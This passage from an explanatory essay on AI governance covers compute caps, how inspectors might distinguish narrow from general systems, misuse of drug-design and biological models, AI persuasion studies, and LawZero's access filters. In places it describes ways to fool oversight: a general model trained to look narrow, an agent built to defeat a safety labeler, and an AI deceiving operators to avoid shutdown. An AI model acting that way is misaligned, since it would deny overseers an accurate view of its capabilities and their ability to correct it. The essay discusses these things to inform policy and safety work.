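The upper limit is low by current standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one on that scale. Any cluster more powerful than 16 NVIDIA H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. If each chip performs roughly 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about four years to reach 10²⁴.

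Supporters of a halt generally want to keep narrow systems. Yudkowsky and Soares would consider an exception for systems like AlphaFold, and Aguirre's Keep The Future Human notes that many of the best narrow systems need far less computing than its proposed limits would allow. A computing limit would therefore exempt many of them without anyone having to define "narrow". Aguirre's liability rule, however, would require a court to judge whether a system was too autonomous, general and intelligent. The rule could also apply to a dangerous agent that took little computing to train, which a computing limit would miss.

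Axios' *First look* describes a third proposal, from the nonprofit research group AI Futures Project, for a verified slowdown by the United States and China that would postpone superintelligence until 2040. Companies would keep scaling up slowly and disclose everything except the trained models' internal settings. The disclosures would give outsiders more information about what a system can do, but the plan wouldn't keep systems narrow permanently.

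### Telling a narrow system from a general one

Any exemption for narrow AI gives developers a reason to describe their systems as narrow. A commenter on Byrnes's post expected companies to call every upgrade narrow, especially if stopping would help a competitor. Inspectors would therefore need a way to measure whether a system is narrow.

Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is the easiest thing to check because large training runs need thousands of expensive chips. But it doesn't show what the model learned. An enormous model that could only forecast the weather could exceed a compute limit, while a small general model could stay below it, particularly if developers trained it on a larger model's answers. The larger model's own training wouldn't count toward the small model's total.

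A fixed limit on training compute also becomes less restrictive over time. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of three to six each year. After three years, a training run of 10²⁴ operations could achieve what would take between 2.7 × 10²⁵ and 2.2 × 10²⁶ today. To address this, Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on better training methods, which would require inspectors to monitor research as well as chips.

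Inspectors could look at the training data instead. This would work for AlphaFold, since protein sequences contain nothing about people or institutions. It would wrongly flag Drexler's translator, which learns from text about everything but only translates. It could also miss a system trained only on computer code, because the data would cover a single subject, but a model that writes good code can affect anything software controls.

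A third option is to test the system on many subjects. But developers can train a general model to refuse questions outside one field, and it would then look narrow until somebody reversed the training. Conversely, a website that passed each question to one of 50 separate specialist models would look general even though none of the models was. A better test might be to train a copy of the model briefly on an unrelated task and see how quickly it learns. That would reveal some hidden breadth, but inspectors would need access to the model itself.

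None of these measurements shows whether a system is an agent. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) defines an agentic oracle as one that can pursue a goal by itself, has access to an outside environment, or both. An oracle answers questions whether or not it is agentic, so inspectors would have to examine the scaffold and its permissions. They would also have to repeat the inspection, since a developer could add an agent loop afterward.

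*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no program can correctly label every agent safe or unsafe. The proof constructs an agent that runs the labeling program on itself. The agent makes a forbidden request if the label is "safe" and only permitted requests if the label is "unsafe", so the label is wrong either way.

This rules out a perfect automatic inspector, but not a useful one. An inspector that rejected every agent that was hard to analyse would label this one unsafe, and the mistake would be harmless because the agent would then behave safely. The inspector would also reject many good systems, but developers could make this less common by using simple scaffolds whose permissions are easy to check.

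### What current law restricts

Existing laws regulate some large models and some uses of AI, but they don't require systems to stay narrow or non-agentic. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. The developer then has to assess and reduce that risk, but the Act doesn't prohibit training such a model. The Act's duties for high-risk AI depend mainly on what the system is used for, such as hiring. The National Law Review reported that a July 2026 amendment postponed these duties until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

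In the United States, New York's RAISE Act will impose duties on developers of frontier models from January 2027. In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Neither measure sets the kind of cap on computing power that Aguirre or Scher and colleagues want, and neither bars a company from putting an oracle in a loop. A company that did so could still be sued if the resulting agent broke into someone's computer or caused other damage.

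## What harm a system without goals can still do

A system that never becomes part of an agent can still cause harm through the people who use it. Suppose a predictor with no preference about how people use its output estimates that a compound is deadly. A drug company could use that estimate to reject the compound, and a poisoner could use the same estimate to choose it.

Removing a system's goals prevents it from doing harm on purpose, such as deceiving its operators so that they won't switch it off. But the system can still give a poisoner the information they need. People can also cause harm unknowingly when they use its output, for example by carrying out a plan with a hidden danger or reacting to a forecast in a way that makes it come true.

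Removing goals may make misuse easier in one respect. A chatbot trained to avoid harm may refuse to help a poisoner, but a predictor without goals has no goal of avoiding harm, so something outside it has to block the request.

### Drug-design software and biological models

The best-known example of misusing a narrow system is a demonstration by its own developers, which Fabio Urbina and colleagues described in 2022. The organisers of a Swiss arms-control conference had asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug-development company, to speak about how people could misuse its technology. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) explains that the company changed its software to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Within hours, the software had generated 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic, including a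 known nerve agent. The researchers said that in decades of using computers to improve health, they had never thought about misuse.

The software had no model of people or institutions, so it met the usual standard for a safe narrow system. But a program that can avoid poisonous molecules must contain some information about what makes a molecule poisonous, and that information can be used equally well to find poisons.

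The company didn't make any of the molecules, so the exercise showed only that software could propose them. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) called the fear of AI-designed chemical weapons unreasonable and pointed out that the world already has plenty of chemical weapons. This is a fair criticism of the more alarming headlines. A list of candidates matters less if an attacker already has known poisons to choose from and finds it hard to make any of them. But that may not hold in every field where AI can design things.

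Urbina and colleagues recommended that companies let outsiders use such models through a controlled online service and that researchers have a hotline for reporting suspected misuse. They also briefed the White House science office, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*.

Biology has since become the greater worry. Developers now train models on proteins and DNA much as they train language models on text, and these models can propose new proteins and whole genomes. Researchers have used them to design working viruses that infect bacteria. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) found no published case of anyone using AI to design a new human pathogen and then confirming in a laboratory that it worked. They stress that a new sequence isn't necessarily dangerous, since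 a pathogen needs several other traits to cause an epidemic. The same models can also speed up work on vaccines and antibiotics.

Few of these tools have any protection against misuse. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of an international scientific assessment, reports that 3% of 375 tools have any safeguards. It also reports that 23% of the highest-performing tools have high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of those are fully open-source. Chan and colleagues report the same 61.5% from a detailed assessment of 57 tools, which would be about eight of 13 tools. That is a small number, but any number of people can use even one freely available tool.

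Chatbot safeguards don't transfer well to these models. A chatbot can refuse a request because it processes the user's words, but a model that only processes DNA sequences has no representation of what the user intends. Chan and colleagues therefore argue that most of the protection has to come from outside the model. They recommend checking who gets access, leaving dangerous data out of training, monitoring use, and screening both the designs and the orders to DNA manufacturers. They don't expect any one of these measures to be enough. For example, further training can restore some of what developers left out, and once developers release a model for anyone to download, they can no longer monitor its use or withdraw access.

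Some of this already exists as software. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a program that screens designs, attaches a signed record of each check and gives users different levels of access depending on the risk and their credentials. But it still needs a real institution to verify those credentials.

Many narrow tools are hard to use, which keeps out people without training, but this protection is also weakening. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body, warns that general AI agents can already choose and operate several such tools, and so may reduce the expertise a person needs. A narrow system could therefore become more dangerous without any change to it, because somebody else released a general one.

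### A laboratory trial with novices

A general question-answering system might help an attacker by explaining each step in ordinary language. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such explanations help in a real laboratory. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. They had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet but no AI. The others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Neither group received instructions for the tasks.

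The researchers' main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI did so (5.2%), and five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups said YouTube had helped them most. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

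This is reassuring, but less so than the headline figures suggest. The researchers chose the size of the trial expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks and usually got further before failing. Combining the results for all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. A very large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one is quite possible.

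The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, both of which would make a real attempt harder. But the participants were beginners, and Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university training in biology could benefit more, because they can ask better questions and recognise bad answers.

The trial's biggest limitation is that its models are old. It ended in August 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since then. No laboratory trial appears to have tested 2026 models. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, but its tasks were all on a computer. They also mention critics who think trials like Hong's understate the risk because hands-on skill is less of a barrier than people assume. The trial is good evidence that in mid-2025 an answer-only system could not turn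 most beginners into competent virologists in eight weeks, but it is a poor guide to what the best current systems could do.

### Influence through words alone

Persuasion doesn't require a laboratory, so an answer-only system might be much more effective at it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message for about 14 minutes, then rated their agreement again. A program randomly assigned each participant a human or an AI partner without telling them which. The researchers compared the changes in their ratings with those of people who had chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

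The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, since the best in most groups could win £1,000. The 56 elite debaters, who included four world champions, also chose the issues and were paid for about eight hours of research.

| Human persuaders | Points they moved people | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
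| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. After this coaching, the debaters still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. They matched only a version of the AI that had to write as briefly and slowly as they did. The debaters averaged 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds, while the AI normally wrote 294 words almost instantly. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come mainly from how much information it can fit into a conversation.

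In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had long raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

These results are strong evidence that an answer-only system can have substantial effects. The AI changed people's beliefs and actions through text alone, which is what an oracle produces. It could not send money, run code or contact anyone else.

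However, when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither the AI nor the humans still had a detectable effect on donations. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, and giving away part of a £1 bonus is an easy decision. The experiments don't show that an AI could talk a trained operator into breaking a safety rule, the usual fear among people who study oracles.

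The researchers told the AI to persuade participants, so the study shows what people could do with such a system. Making the system honest would remove only part of the danger. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants were bad at telling them apart. A campaign could therefore persuade voters with accurate claims that all favoured one side. It could also ask an honest predictor how a voter would react to each of a thousand messages, then send the one with the best predicted result.

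A system that returns only a probability would be much less persuasive than one that can hold a conversation. This is a reason to limit the length of an oracle's answers as well as its access to tools, though short answers would be less useful to a scientist who wanted an explanation.

### Honest mistakes that many people act on

A predictor can also do harm when everyone involved means well, because everyone who relies on it can make the same mistake at once. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each ask their own expert whether a drug is safe, and each expert independently has a 1% chance of missing a fatal side effect. About ten hospitals will make the mistake, and the others may notice that patients are dying at those ten. If all the hospitals instead rely on one predictor with the same 1% chance of missing it, the average number of mistaken hospitals is still ten, but there is a 1% chance that all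 1,000 will give patients the drug, leaving no hospital to compare them with.

People may also stop checking a system that is usually right. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, another summary of the international assessment, describes early evidence that relying on AI weakens critical thinking and encourages "automation bias", the tendency to trust a computer's results even when something contradicts them. A doctor who wrongly overrules the predictor will probably also face harder questions than one who wrongly follows it, which gives doctors another reason to defer to it.

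LawZero's cautious Predictor should make fewer mistakes through overconfidence, but Fornasiere and colleagues say it has no drive to settle a question by seeking new evidence. If two theories fit the existing data equally well, it averages over both. This is deliberate, because a system that wanted to run experiments would have a reason to act on the world. People therefore have to notice which data are missing and collect them.

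### The power of whoever controls the oracle

An oracle with no goals of its own can still help people pursue theirs, simply by answering questions accurately. Suppose an investment fund makes 1,000 independent even-money bets of $1 million each. Without special knowledge, it can expect to win half of them and break even. If private access to an oracle raises its success rate to only 55%, it can expect to make $100 million, and its chance of losing money overall is less than one in a thousand. A government could similarly ask which army officers would support a coup, or which of its critics could organise a successful protest.

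Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways persuasive AI could concentrate power. The richest campaigns and companies might get the best systems. Or everyone might have equal access, but developers would decide which positions the systems would argue for. They add that cheap persuasion could also help small charities compete with large ones.

Open release would give everyone the same oracle, but Aguirre argues in Keep The Future Human that it conflicts with safety, because users can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. He also doubts that open release would spread power very far, since a few companies still dominate operating systems despite free alternatives. He prefers publicly owned or nonprofit AI, and assistants that have a duty to put their users' interests above those of the company that provides them.

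Any measure that keeps an oracle away from poisoners also requires someone to decide who may use it. Public ownership would make that person more accountable in a well-run democracy, but it would do little to protect people whose own government was asking the oracle about protests.

### What LawZero's restrictions would rule out

Bengio and colleagues leave deliberate misuse outside their safety argument, but LawZero has a plan for it. Fornasiere and colleagues say governments or developers will need to restrict access to the Scientist AI. For a public version, they hope two rules would be enough: users could ask only factual questions, and could not ask how agents would behave. A second copy of the system, working much like the guardrail, would block questions that broke the rules or seemed too dangerous.

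Without the rule about agents, a user who could not get instructions for making an illegal drug might ask what an expert chemist would do in the same situation. The rule would also prevent the campaign from asking how voters would react to its messages. But it would block many useful questions about people too.

| Question | Would the rules allow it? |
|---|---|
| Does this compound bind to this protein? | Yes |
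| Will this alloy crack at 800°C? | Yes |
| Will patients keep taking a drug that makes them tired? | No, because it asks how people will behave |
| Will a carbon tax reduce emissions? | Probably not, because the answer depends on how companies and drivers react |
| Will this chatbot deceive its user? | No, because it asks how an AI agent will behave |
| Which of these compounds could kill a patient? | Only if the filter judges the answer safe |

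The rules would allow questions about most of mathematics, physics, chemistry and molecular biology, but would exclude much of economics, public health and politics. Fornasiere and colleagues want the Scientist AI to answer questions such as how a policy would affect carbon emissions, so they would have to relax the rule or keep such questions for approved users. The guardrail that LawZero wants to sell to companies also has to predict what AI agents will do. The rules would presumably permit this, because they apply to members of the public and not to other parts of the system.

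The harm filter has a different problem: it can block far more honest questions than malicious ones, because honest questions are so much more common. Suppose one in 10,000 questions about toxicity comes from a poisoner, and the filter blocks 99% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. Out of a million questions, it blocks 99 of the 100 malicious ones and 9,999 honest ones, or about 100 honest questions for every malicious one. A drug-safety team that asks such questions all day would soon look for another system.

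Giving verified hospitals and laboratories more access would reduce that drawback. It would also help with questions about behaviour. For example, a public-health agency needs to know how many people will follow its advice during an epidemic. But the most dangerous questions about people are ones a government or large company might want to ask, and these organisations are the most likely to get approval. The system's operator could ask such questions without using the public version.
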